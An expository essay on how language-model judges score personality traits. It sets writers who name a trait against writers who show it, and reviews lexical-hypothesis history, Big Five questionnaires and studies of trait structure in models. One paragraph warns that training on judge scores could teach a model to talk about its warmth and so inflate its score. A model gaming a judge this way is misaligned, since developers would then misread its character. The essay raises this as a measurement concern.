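# Trait words and trait behavior in language-model judges of personality

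## Trait words, personality questionnaires and language-model judges

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way, such as being orderly or sociable. Psychologists have mostly measured traits by giving people questionnaires about themselves or by asking their acquaintances to rate them. Researchers now also prompt language models to act as judges and rate or label the trait expressed in a text. The text may be a person's essay or diary, but it is often the output of another language model whose character they want to check.

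Suppose a judge has to rate two short texts for conscientiousness, the trait of people who plan, keep order and finish what they start. Both texts are invented. The first reads:

> I am extremely organized, everyone tells me so. Plan for Saturday's move: the van comes at nine, unless that was Sunday. Somebody should get boxes. Load the kitchen first, then pack it. I'll look for the keys when we get there.

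The second reads:

> The van comes at nine on Saturday; I rang on Tuesday to check. The boxes are in the hall with a room name on each. We pack the kitchen last and keep the kettle out. Dana has the spare keys in case I get stuck in traffic.

The first writer names the trait by using a word for it to describe himself, while the second shows it by being organized in the text itself, without ever mentioning organization. Most readers would quickly score the second text higher, but the first writer's claim is also evidence. People know things about themselves that a five-line plan cannot reveal, and a single muddled plan may only mean a bad day. Psychologists have built most of their personality instruments on statements like "I am extremely organized." How they came to do that explains a good deal about what a language model has had the chance to learn.

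### From the thesaurus to the Big Five

In 1884 Francis Galton, the English pioneer of statistics, used Roget's Thesaurus to gauge how many aspects of character there were to measure. He sampled pages of its index and, in a passage that Pearson quotes in *Life of Francis Galton*, estimated that it contained "fully one thousand words expressive of character", each with its own shade of meaning but overlapping with some of the others. In the same work Galton also suggested recording people's definite acts in definite emergencies, but the tradition that led to today's questionnaires built on trait words instead.

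Such a count assumes what psychologists call the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people develop words for the personality differences they care about, and single words for the most important ones. Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020), in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages*, trace its simplest form to the German philosopher Ludwig Klages in 1926. The reasoning is that people who recognize the traits of those around them decide better how to deal with them, so a society will find words for the traits that matter.

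If that is right, a psychologist can find the traits worth measuring by reading a dictionary. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert did so in 1936. They collected 17,953 words from Webster's unabridged dictionary, according to Johnson (2023) in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*. Allport called the list "a semantic nightmare", according to John, Naumann and Soto (2008) in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, the main modern history of this work. He and Odbert sorted the words into lasting traits ("sociable"), passing states ("elated"), social judgments ("worthy") and a fourth group of physical qualities, talents and doubtful cases. Nearly all later research started from the first group, which had about 4,500 words.

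Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 words to 35 variables in the 1940s, mainly because factor analysis of a longer list would have taken too much calculation. Factor analysis starts with many people's ratings on many adjectives and the correlations among those adjectives. For example, people rated high on "orderly" tend to be rated high on "dependable" too. The analysis then derives a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for most of those correlations. It also gives each adjective a loading on each factor, a number that measures how closely the adjective follows that factor. The researcher names a factor by looking at the adjectives that load highly on it.

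Cattell believed he had found a dozen factors, but others who reanalyzed his data could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analyzed correlations from eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Their result still depended on Cattell's drastically shortened list of words, so Warren Norman compiled a new list from the dictionary and sorted it into 75 categories of meaning. Lewis Goldberg then had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and in 1990 he reported the same five factors, which stayed almost the same under different methods of calculation. He also tested shorter lists of familiar words, and in 1992 he published a set of 100 adjectives, chosen because each marks only one factor.

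The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Goldberg coined the name in 1981 to stress how broad each factor is. The factors began as a pattern in how people apply adjectives to themselves and one another.

### From adjective to questionnaire item

Norman's early markers for conscientiousness were "orderly", "responsible" and "dependable". Some questionnaires use such adjectives with little added wording. The *Ten Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)* page from UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, gives the conscientiousness item as "Dependable, self-disciplined", which respondents rate from 1 to 7 as a description of themselves.

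People answer single adjectives less consistently than they answer adjectives with some explanation attached. Oliver John and two colleagues therefore wrote the items of the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, by adding a little context to one or two marker adjectives. "Persevering" became "Perseveres until the task is finished". Other items stayed close to the plain word, such as "Tends to be disorganized", which counts against conscientiousness.

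Goldberg also wrote most of the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items. Its *New IPIP 50 item scale* measures the same five factors as his 1992 adjectives, but many of its items describe habits, such as "Follow a schedule", "Get chores done right away" and the negatively scored "Leave my belongings around". John and colleagues also list specific acts as examples of each trait. The wordings below run from the bare trait name to the most specific act.

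| Form | Wording for conscientiousness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | orderly | John and colleagues, after Norman |
| Adjective pair | Dependable, self-disciplined | UBC Sauder |
| Adjective in a phrase | Tends to be disorganized (low pole) | John and colleagues |
| Habit | Follow a schedule | International Personality Item Pool |
| Specific act | Double-check a term paper for typing and spelling errors | John and colleagues |

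A pole is one end of a trait scale, here the disorganized end. Even the items at the bottom of the table rely on self-report, a respondent's own answer to a question about her traits. When she agrees that she double-checks her term papers, nobody has observed whether she does.

For conscientiousness, questionnaire phrases that add context to trait adjectives measure practically the same thing as the adjectives alone. Among 829 Berkeley students who filled in several questionnaires, John and colleagues found that conscientiousness scores from the Big Five Inventory and from a list of bare adjectives correlated at 0.96, after correcting for the random error in each. Self-reports of conscientiousness also reflect something other people can see. In a separate community sample, they correlated at 0.47 with the combined ratings of three peers, though the peers answered the same items and so used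 the same vocabulary.

The last step is the popular description. John and colleagues define conscientiousness as socially prescribed impulse control that helps people work toward goals, with examples including planning, organizing and following rules. The UBC Sauder page draws its summary of the Big Five from academic sources, including Goldberg's 1992 adjective paper. A still shorter definition for a careers page or a magazine quiz would be something like "conscientious people are organized and reliable", which is more or less the list of adjectives the psychologists started with. This text is all public, and much of it is free to copy, so it very probably appears many times in language models' training data.

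### Limits of the lexical hypothesis

The lexical hypothesis is the best reason for trusting trait vocabulary, meaning the adjectives, nouns and stock phrases that name a trait or paraphrase a questionnaire item about it. Tests of the hypothesis have had mixed results. Gerard Saucier and Goldberg argued in 1996 that if a trait matters more, people should have more synonyms for it and use its names more often. *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (Dustin Wood, 2015) checked these predictions on 498 common English adjectives, whose importance American participants rated. According to Joshua Wood and colleagues' summary, the more important traits had neither more synonyms nor more frequently used names. Their names did correlate more strongly with other trait words, which was a third prediction.

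Leising, Scharloth and colleagues (2014) found the opposite about frequency in *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*. They had German participants describe people they knew, which yielded 624 adjectives, and separately collected ratings of how important each characteristic was. Terms for more important characteristics appeared more often, both in the descriptions and in nearly 500 million words of online writing. The two studies covered different languages and gathered words differently, so each result may well be right for its own material.

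Roivainen (2022), in *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, notes that the adjectives at the core of the five factors are no more frequent in printed books than "blended" ones, which load moderately on several factors. "Honest", for example, falls between agreeableness and conscientiousness and marks neither well, so a Big Five scale is little help in measuring honesty. Yet "honest person" appears in books about as often as the combined total for the same phrase with each of the hundred rarest adjectives in a standard list of 339.

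The choice of words to analyze also affects which factors appear. In *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, Saucier (2007) reviewed studies that included many words for moods or many strongly evaluative words, and none of them recovered the Big Five when extracting five factors. The Big Five appear most reliably in Germanic and Slavic languages and less reliably elsewhere. A single factor, with desirable qualities at one pole and undesirable ones at the other, appears much more consistently. This should concern anyone who reads trait scores, whether from a person or a judge, because a high conscientiousness score may partly reflect sounding like a good person.

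Most of these studies analyzed adjectives and, as *An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* points out, largely left out verbs and nouns. This is a serious omission for the two moving plans, because the second writer rang the van company, put room names on the boxes and gave Dana the keys, and an inventory of adjectives has no entry for any of these actions.

Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don’t Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students to describe themselves in about 500 words and to fill in a revised, 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory. The students also listed words they would use for people high or low on each trait. Their 671 words overlapped by just under 20% with 405 adjectives from Goldberg's older list, so trait vocabulary changes over time, or at least differs from group to group. Karl and Fischer counted how often each student used words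 from each list in the self-description. For words for high conscientiousness, the count correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.04 with the older list and 0.18 with the students' own. Correlations were strongest for extraversion, at 0.21 to 0.31 in absolute value.

Counting single words does not distinguish "organized" from "not organized", which probably lowers these figures. A language model that processes whole sentences should do better. But the students who used more conscientious-sounding words about themselves were barely more likely to report being conscientious when asked directly on a questionnaire.

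### How a judge produces a score

A judge's prompt must include the text, a trait (by name, by definition or both) and a scale. The researcher might write "Rate the writer's conscientiousness from 1, very low, to 5, very high", and paste one of the moving plans underneath. The model then computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Usually it generates one of these pieces, such as "4", and a program records the number. Some researchers ask for a label such as "high" instead, or have the model write out its reasons before the score. If the probabilities are available, a researcher can also average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. For example, if the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

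This procedure does not distinguish the word "organized" from descriptions of organized behavior. How the model turns text into a score depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. The training text very likely includes the questionnaires, where "organized" and "conscientiousness" appear together. It also includes novels, work emails and complaints about flatmates, which describe careful behavior without naming a trait. A model could have learned to judge from either kind of material, and we cannot tell which from its score alone.

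When a text contains both trait vocabulary and the matching behavior, as ordinary prose easily can, a high score doesn't show how much the judge relied on each. Separating their effects requires texts in which the two don't occur together, such as the two plans, or experiments that change the words but not the behavior. How much each matters may also differ between judges. Most published experiments used small models or models that have since been replaced, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

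Anyone who measures a model's character risks ranking models wrongly. A model that keeps mentioning how much it cares could score as warmer than one that patiently helps. Training makes the problem worse. A developer who wants a warmer model may generate many replies, have a judge score them for warmth, and train the model on the highest scorers. If the scores mostly depend on trait words, the model learns to talk about its warmth, and the same judge will give it a higher score when the developer checks the result.

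## What language models know about trait words

A judge can reward a trait word only if the model has learned how that word relates to the trait in the prompt. Language models have learned a lot about these relationships. Researchers can measure this knowledge by checking which trait words a model treats as similar, without observing or questioning people.

### Trait structure without people

Goldberg had people rate themselves on adjectives, which gave each adjective a list of numbers, one from each person. To repeat the exercise with a model, a researcher needs another source for each adjective's numbers. One source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers call a list of activations a vector, or an embedding if it is meant to represent the meaning of a whole word or sentence. Another source is the probability that the model assigns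 to the adjective as a description of each text in a set.

The remaining arithmetic is the same as for people. In an invented example, "organized" has the list 2, 5, 1, "tidy" has 3, 6, 2 and "sloppy" has 5, 2, 6. The first two lists rise and fall together, so they correlate at 1, while "sloppy" does the reverse and correlates at −1 with both. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their correlations are less extreme. The correlations between all pairs of adjectives form a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each adjective. Factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, then reduces the matrix to a few dimensions. The first component accounts for the most variation, the second for the most of what remains, and so on.

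"Organized" and "dependable" correlate in human ratings because raters apply both words to the same people, and in a model because both words fit into similar stretches of text. If the lexical hypothesis is right, the human and model correlation matrices should look much the same.

### Filling in the blanks

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, compared a language model with human ratings on 435 adjectives. The human data were 507 self-ratings and 392 peer ratings, which Saucier and Goldberg had used in 1996 to recover the Big Five. The model was DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in missing words. The researchers put each adjective into a sentence such as "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and organized personality". To fill the blanks, the model has to compute which words would go well with "organized". For each adjective, Cutler and Condon averaged the model's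 vectors for the two blanks into a list of 1,024 numbers, then analyzed the correlations among these lists. They did not use the predicted words themselves.

The first three components resembled those in the human ratings. Congruence, which compares the loadings of two components and equals 1 when their patterns are identical, was 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon follow a guideline that treats similarity as fair from 0.85 upward, which only the first component reaches. The first component had words like "amiable" and "sincere" at one end, the second ran from "impetuous" to "sedate", and the third ran from "exacting" to "lax". These are roughly agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness.

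Neuroticism and openness did not emerge as separate components. Averaged over eight differently worded sentences, the first five components accounted for 20.0, 12.6, 9.3, 5.4 and 4.5% of the variation, and the content of the last two changed with the wording. Cutler and Condon also tried 17 other models, and none recovered either trait as a separate component.

The model was good at picking the sense of a word that applies to people. Its nearest neighbors for "cold" included "aloof" and "unfriendly", and those for "transparent" included "candid" and "frank". The human raters did worse on "transparent", which in their data was closest to "animated", "gossipy" and "meek". But the model placed the rare word "weariless" next to "dull" and "lethargic", although it means nearly the opposite.

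Correlations between adjectives were also much stronger in the model, averaging 0.248 in absolute value compared with 0.086 in the ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute this to less noise in the model. They are probably partly right, since raters misread words and answer carelessly. But some organized people really are undependable, and ratings of actual people can accurately record this, which lowers the correlation between the two words. Psychologists began debating in the 1970s how far human ratings themselves reflect word meaning.

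### Adjectives for the author of a story

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave their models 208 personal stories to describe. GPT-4 wrote each story from one of 32 personality profiles, which covered every combination of high and low on the Big Five. One profile, for example, was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention its assigned traits, and the dataset excluded stories that contained trait words anyway.

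Suh and colleagues then gave each story to open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for one adjective describing the author. They recorded the log-probability of each of Goldberg's 100 adjectives as the answer. Some adjectives are more common than others. In Llama 3.1 70B, "introverted" averaged −5.7, or about 1 in 300, while "unenvious" averaged −20.0, or about 1 in 500 million. The researchers therefore centered the log-probabilities to show whether an adjective was more or less probable than usual for a given story. They used singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to reduce the table of 208 stories and 100 adjectives to a few dimensions. The first five accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and Suh and colleagues matched them one to one with the Big Five.

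This is weaker evidence for a natural five-factor structure than it looks. GPT-4 wrote the stories to vary on five traits, so a model that detects those differences will produce about five dimensions whether or not its knowledge of trait words has that structure. For the same reason, the 74.3% is not comparable with Cutler and Condon's percentages. The match with the Big Five is also loose. The adjective with the highest loading on the "extraversion" dimension is "careless", and the top three on the "openness" dimension are "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn".

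The adjectives followed the content of stories that did not contain the trait words, which is the more useful result for understanding judges. The sign of a story's score on the first dimension matched its assigned extraversion in 89.9% of cases. For the other four traits, the figure was between 72.6% and 81.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, GPT-4 wrote these stories to express assigned traits, and carelessness is probably easier to detect in a story written to express it than in a careless person's diary.

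### Clusters that do not look like personality

Another way to find structure is to sort words into groups. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) used k-means clustering to group 2,818 trait adjectives by their vectors from an embedding model specialized in personality text. K-means uses a fixed number of groups and assigns each word to the group with the nearest center. With six groups, the tightest one included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". Bouguettaya and Stuart conclude that a negative dimension, rather than a set of distinct traits, mainly organizes these words. They suspect that simple features of the words are responsible, and all five examples begin with a negative prefix.

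They then tested the groups on up to a million Reddit comments by counting how often each community used adjectives from each group. One negative group accounted for over 83% of adjective use in most communities, so the groups were of little use for distinguishing between them. Grouping the adjectives by their use on Reddit helped only a little. For comparison, Bouguettaya and Stuart averaged the vectors of 50 standard Big Five adjectives for each trait and sorted all the other adjectives around these five averages. The resulting groups described the communities better. For example, neuroticism-related adjectives were most common in the marriage forum, at 19.1% of adjective use.

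It also found the most conscientiousness-related language, 15.5%, in the forum on ADHD, a disorder that makes it hard to plan and stay organized. People there presumably write about organization because they struggle with it. A judge that counted conscientiousness words would rank them the most conscientious people on the site.

The study does not refute Cutler and Condon. K-means puts every word into a single group, so it cannot represent "honest" as partly agreeable and partly conscientious, or "tidy" and "sloppy" as two poles of one scale. The researchers judged how well each version described communities by how nuanced and interpretable the differences looked to them. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that their embedding model may also have favored the Big Five because of how its maker built it. On a numerical test of fit to 300 questionnaire items, the Big Five version and the six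 groups scored almost the same (0.3121 and 0.3082).

The negative group fits the good-versus-bad factor from Saucier's review of human studies. Cutler and Condon's weakest models also recovered little beyond their first component, the one with "amiable" and "sincere". Models may learn whether a trait word is positive or negative more reliably than they learn anything else about it.

### Trait directions and fictional characters

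*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It uses scales with two named poles, such as cowardly to brave, and derives the model's side of the comparison from behavior the model writes out, not from adjectives alone.

The human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters from 1 to 100 on such scales. After filtering, Geng and colleagues had 2,000 characters. They averaged each character's ratings on each scale, which gave them a list of 2,000 numbers per scale, and then correlated every pair of lists to build a matrix. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as loyal, those two scales correlate. When the researchers split the raters randomly into two groups and built a matrix from each, the two matrices correlated at 0.998.

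Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten situations for each scale in which people at the two poles would act differently, without mentioning either pole. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, then described what it would do in each situation. Its prompt gave it a character and a pole, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". Each pole had five characters, the ones human raters had placed closest to it. Another model judged the responses and removed those that did not clearly express the intended pole. Its labels agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with one another.

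Geng and colleagues averaged Qwen's layer-20 activations over the remaining responses for each pole. Each average is a list of 3,584 numbers. They subtracted one pole's average from the other's to get a direction for the scale. This worked for 385 scales, and correlating their directions gives the model's matrix.

The two matrices contain the same 73,920 pairs of scales, and their entries correlate at 0.77, compared with about zero expected by chance. Synonyms could explain part of this agreement, but the correlation is still 0.71 without pairs from groups of scales that raters treat as nearly interchangeable. Agreement is highest for scales like "empath to psychopath" and close to zero for "Coke to Pepsi", which the quiz also included. Two components, intellectual competence and warmth, account for 59% of the variation among the model's directions. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found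 the same two dimensions in people's judgments of trait words in 1968.

Geng and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt on the 220 scales for which all three worked. The matrix correlation was 0.635 when the prompt named only the trait, 0.707 when it named only a character, and 0.775 when it named both. So a trait word alone is enough for Qwen to produce behavior from which much of the human structure can be recovered.

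The gain from adding characters is harder to interpret because the researchers chose them from the same ratings that make up the human matrix. If raters put the same villain at the top of both "cunning" and "cruel", the responses for both scales will draw on that villain, making their directions more alike. The figure of 0.635, which uses the trait alone, avoids this problem. But it covers only the 255 of 402 scales that produced enough clear responses, and it leaves out many difficult ones because Qwen often declined to act out harmful poles when given only the trait.

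Geng and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model and did not check whether changing its activations would change its behavior. A model can contain this structure without using it when it scores a text.

### Predicting answers from wording

Questionnaires provide a further test because many of their items describe habits instead of using single adjectives. A model that has learned how "Follow a schedule" relates to "Leave my belongings around" should be able to predict how people's answers to the two correlate.

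Early attempts to use item wording to predict how survey answers correlate failed for personality. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf et al., 2014) used text algorithms that compare words by the documents they occur in. According to the review in *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026), similarity in wording explained 47% to 79% of the variation in how answers correlated for surveys about working life. It explained almost nothing for a Big Five questionnaire. Arnulf and colleagues later suggested that Big Five items sample a wide range of past behavior, so the answers contain information that the wording lacks.

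Newer models do much better. Yanitski and Westbury report that the predictions of an embedding model by Hommel and Arslan (2025) correlated at 0.59 with the true correlations between single items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales, after adjustment for sampling error. The figure for scales is higher because averaging over a scale's items removes many of the errors. But Hommel and Arslan had trained their model on correlations between people's answers to other items, and *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that Wulff and Mata (2025) did the same with 200,000 pairs of items. Both models therefore use information that wording alone cannot provide.

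Yanitski and Westbury used a general embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, without such training. Across 50 Big Five items and 874,434 respondents, the similarity in meaning between two items correlated at 0.46 with how similarly people answered them. The model's main weakness was handling opposites. Items at opposite poles of the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for items about different traits, although people answer opposites in opposite ways. The embeddings represented an item's topic better than the pole it described. The analysis also grouped most extraversion items with several agreeableness items. A judge that reads a whole text and writes out a score need not have these faults, because embedding models do a different task.

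In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields to estimate the correlations for 249 pairs of personality items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". They also tested PersonalityMap, a specialized network trained on 992,003 pairs with known correlations, none of which were in the test. The table gives the average error of a single person or model run, and the correlation between the pooled estimates and the true values.

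| Predictor | Average error | Correlation with true values, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Both chat models, which dated from 2024, had smaller errors than most individual academics. Yet pooled estimates from people, even laypeople, ranked the pairs more accurately than the models did. Schoenegger and colleagues think the chat models were better at guessing how large such correlations usually are, while people were better at telling which pairs belong together. Pooling also helped people more, because it combined at least 16 people's estimates for each pair but only three runs of each chat model.

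A model may also get the right relationships from single words. In *Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, Zhao, Iwai and colleagues (2025) told Mistral 7B that it had one characteristic, such as making friends easily, and had it answer 60 Big Five items. They repeated this for 120 characteristics. A factor analysis gave five factors that roughly matched the Big Five, with some exceptions. For example, "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up", a conscientiousness item, had its highest loading on the agreeableness factor. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model relied on keywords instead of whole sentences, perhaps because it is small. They did not test this, and a person might also think that leaving a mess for others is unkind.

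Questionnaire items and trait adjectives seem to be closely connected inside a model. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derives a direction in a model's activations for each Big Five trait from questionnaire items alone. These directions also separate adjectives at the high pole of a trait from those at the low pole. This fits how the questionnaires were written, since their writers often started from those adjectives.

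Models can also write personality questionnaire items from little relevant information. The Jerusalem Post reports that Monsa, Zohar and Arzy (2026) had ChatGPT write personality questionnaires and predict how a population would answer them, and that its predictions were accurate. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 wrote personality-style items even when its source was a Bosch oven manual. The researchers caution that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

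### From related words to conduct

Cutler and Condon's matrix relates trait words to each other but not to behavior. It has rows for "organized" and "dependable" but none for writing a room name on a box. Someone who memorized a thesaurus in a language she doesn't speak would have the same problem. She could say which trait words belong together and which are opposites, and her similarity matrix would agree well with a native speaker's, but she could not watch a person labeling boxes and pick the right word. A judge needs that link between behavior and trait words to score the second moving plan from the previous section.

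The native speaker knows the same matrix and still recognizes organized people, so a model's knowledge of trait words is no evidence that it fails to recognize behavior. We should expect a high matrix correlation both from a judge that counts trait words and from one that reads behavior well, and therefore cannot use it to distinguish them.

The meanings of words also leave out some facts about people. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues (2026), in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. The two occur together, plausibly for bodily reasons, but people don't describe them in similar terms. Feraco and Toffalini point out more generally in *SEMbeddings* (2025) that language models cannot directly detect social, contextual or genetic reasons why two characteristics go together.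 They can learn of such reasons only if somebody has written about them or their effects.

Evidence that a model recognizes a trait has to come from texts that show the trait without naming it, such as the stories in Suh and colleagues. Geng and colleagues also used such texts. They took quoted lines from 256 characters they had not used to derive the directions, and checked that the lines contained almost no trait words. They then measured how closely Qwen's activations for these lines matched each of the 385 directions. For the median character, this profile correlated with human ratings at 0.33, or at 0.40 on the 195 scales where the two matrices agreed best. The clearest failures were characters whose speech doesn't match their actions. For example, Little John's blunt lines were scored as cold and self-interested, but human raters, who know what he does in the story, find him warm.

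Even this modest agreement may come partly from knowing which traits go together. Raters see brave characters as loyal and introverted ones as reserved, so anyone who gets one trait right can guess others without further evidence. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this pattern to check how coherent a model's self-ratings are, by predicting each of 464 traits from the other 463. Similarly, if a judge inferred nothing from a few lines except that the speaker was a hero, it could rate him brave, loyal, honest and kind, and agree quite well with people who had seen the whole film.

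## The difference between naming a trait and showing it

Separating trait words from behavior is harder than the two moving plans suggest. "I finish chores at once" contains no trait adjective, but it states a habit without showing the writer finish anything. Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, offer a more exact way to distinguish the two. Their linguistic category model sorts the words people use about one another into four levels, from concrete to abstract.

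### Four levels of description

Descriptive action verbs, such as "phone" and "kiss", are the most concrete. Each refers to one activity with a clear beginning and end, and all its instances share some physical feature (phoning always involves a phone). Interpretive action verbs, such as "help" and "cheat", also refer to actions that begin and end, but two acts of helping may have nothing physical in common, and the verb usually implies approval or disapproval. State verbs, such as "trust" and "envy", refer to a mental or emotional state without a definite beginning or end. Adjectives, such as "reliable", are the most abstract and attribute a quality to the person.

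The writer of the second moving plan rang the van company on Tuesday to check the booking. Here is that event at all four levels:

| Level | Sentence | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | She phoned the van company on Tuesday. | An event that a phone bill could confirm | Why she called, and whether she often does such things |
| Interpretive action verb | She checked up on the van company. | A purpose | The day and the phone |
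| State verb | She distrusts the van company. | An attitude that may outlast the call | The action, and any easy way to verify the statement |
| Adjective | She is careful. | A quality that should also appear elsewhere, and next year | The company, the van and the occasion |

Each step down the table takes more guesswork. The same phone call would also fit "She is anxious". Or she may trust the company and have forgotten the time.

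Semin and Fiedler had 80 students rate short sentences built on 72 words from the four levels. The students thought adjectives revealed the most about the person, referred to the most lasting qualities, were the most likely to cause disagreement, and gave the least information about the situation. They rated descriptive action verbs the opposite way. The ratings alone were enough to assign 61 of the 72 words to the right level.

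In another experiment, students estimated how likely an extravert, an introvert or a schemer was to do various things, or to have various qualities, at a seminar, a party or a business deal. Semin and Fiedler checked whether words that went together in these estimates were also similar in meaning. The average correlation was 0.05 for descriptive action verbs and 0.39 for adjectives. People apparently infer one adjective from another partly by meaning, but hardly do so with descriptive action verbs. Semin and Fiedler suggest that this affects how people defend what they say. If challenged, someone who said "Bob lied" has to describe what happened, while someone who said "Bob is dishonest" can add that he is also sly and unreliable, without mentioning any event.

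Writers mostly name traits with adjectives, though they can also use nouns ("a perfectionist") and stock phrases. Showing a trait means acting in the way the trait describes, either in the text itself or in events that the text records. The type of word is only a rough guide to whether a writer is naming or showing. "The boxes are in the hall with a room name on each" has no action verb, but it implies that somebody labeled the boxes. The plan is itself an act of organizing, and a reader could use it on Saturday. The phone call also counts as showing because it is a particular event that somebody could check, but a judge that cannot check it has to rely on the writer's word.

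### Traits as summaries of acts

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) defines a trait as a summary of how often a person performs acts of a certain kind. On this view, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary did arrogant things more often than is normal. The statement doesn't explain why she did them, and it can be true even if she was humble on some days.

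To find out which acts belong to a trait, Buss and Craik asked students to think of, for example, the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. They compiled 100 acts for each of six traits, and other students rated how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the best examples of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the worst. Although the instructions asked for acts, many students named traits instead, writing adjectives such as "argumentative" and "stubborn", which Buss and Craik had to delete.

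Another 100 students reported which of the acts they had performed. Acts belonging to the same trait correlated only weakly with each other, averaging 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the trait. Buss and Craik cite a similar result for conscientiousness from Walter Mischel and Philip Peake, who analyzed 19 measures in 63 college students, such as keeping a tidy room and reading library materials on time. The average correlation between measures was 0.13.

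Such weak correlations are compatible with a stable trait, because chance and circumstance partly cancel out over many acts. If *k* acts correlate with one another at *r* on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their total:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The reliability of a total over *k* acts is the correlation we should expect between that total and a total for *k* other acts of the same kind. If the correlation between single acts, *r*, is 0.13, the reliability is 0.13 for one act, 0.37 for four, 0.75 for 20 and 0.94 for 100.

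The second moving plan records about four careful acts: the phone call, the labels, the kettle and the keys. A reliability of 0.37 is probably too high for them, since they all concern one move, and she may have planned it with unusual care because the last one went badly. Buss and Craik consider a single act "an inadequate basis" for inferring a trait, and a single text is usually not much better.

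Choosing more revealing acts helps only a little. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Elleman and colleagues searched 200 everyday behaviors for the ten most strongly related to each Big Five trait. Even for these ten, the average correlation with the trait was only 0.18 for emotional stability (the low pole of neuroticism) and 0.36 for extraversion. Another search, of 400 behaviors, found a link that few judges would think to look for: people high in intellect (a trait close to openness) more often lounged around the house without clothes on.

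Whether an act shows a trait also depends on the situation. Buss and Craik point out that showing little emotion is aloof when you meet an old friend at the airport but probably not at a formal ceremony. A judge given a reply without the message it answers may be unable to tell what the situation was.

### Hard cases

"I finish chores at once" reports a habit. It has an action verb, so it would seem to fall near the concrete end of the linguistic category model, but it refers to no particular chore or day. It is also nearly identical to the questionnaire item "Get chores done right away". Saucier notes that a description of what someone is doing can become a description of personality if it always applies, as in "always cleaning". Reporting a habit is therefore a way of naming a trait. "I did the dishes before I sat down to write this" is closer to showing the trait, because a flatmate could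 say whether it happened.

"I'm easily the most modest person in this office" names modesty but is a boast. In *The frequency concept of disposition*, Buss and Craik give being "self-praising" as an example of a personality disposition, so an observer can count acts of self-praise like any other act. A judge scoring modesty should lower the score for this sentence, unless the writer is joking.

Readers can often check a writer's claim to be funny immediately. "People say I'm hilarious" contains no joke, but "I bought a book on procrastination in 2011 and I'm told the opening is good" is an attempt at one, and a reader who smiles at it has some direct evidence that the writer is funny. If nobody smiles, the writer has still shown that he likes to joke, which is a different trait. In Buss and Craik's lists, telling a joke at a dinner party is an example of being gregarious, so the same act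 can be evidence for several traits.

An apology is an act even though it consists only of words. Which trait it shows depends on what went wrong and what the writer does next. Continuing to apologize for a minor mistake is one of Buss and Craik's examples of submissiveness. A model that gives the wrong date, apologizes briefly and supplies the right one shows more care than one that apologizes for a whole paragraph and repeats the error.

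Some writers deny a trait while showing it. Suppose someone writes "I'm hopeless at this sort of thing" above a packing list that goes room by room and marks the fragile items. A judge that relied on trait words would lower the writer's conscientiousness score, even though the list is a good reason to raise it. The denial still deserves some weight, since the writer may have spent three evenings on the list because she usually forgets things.

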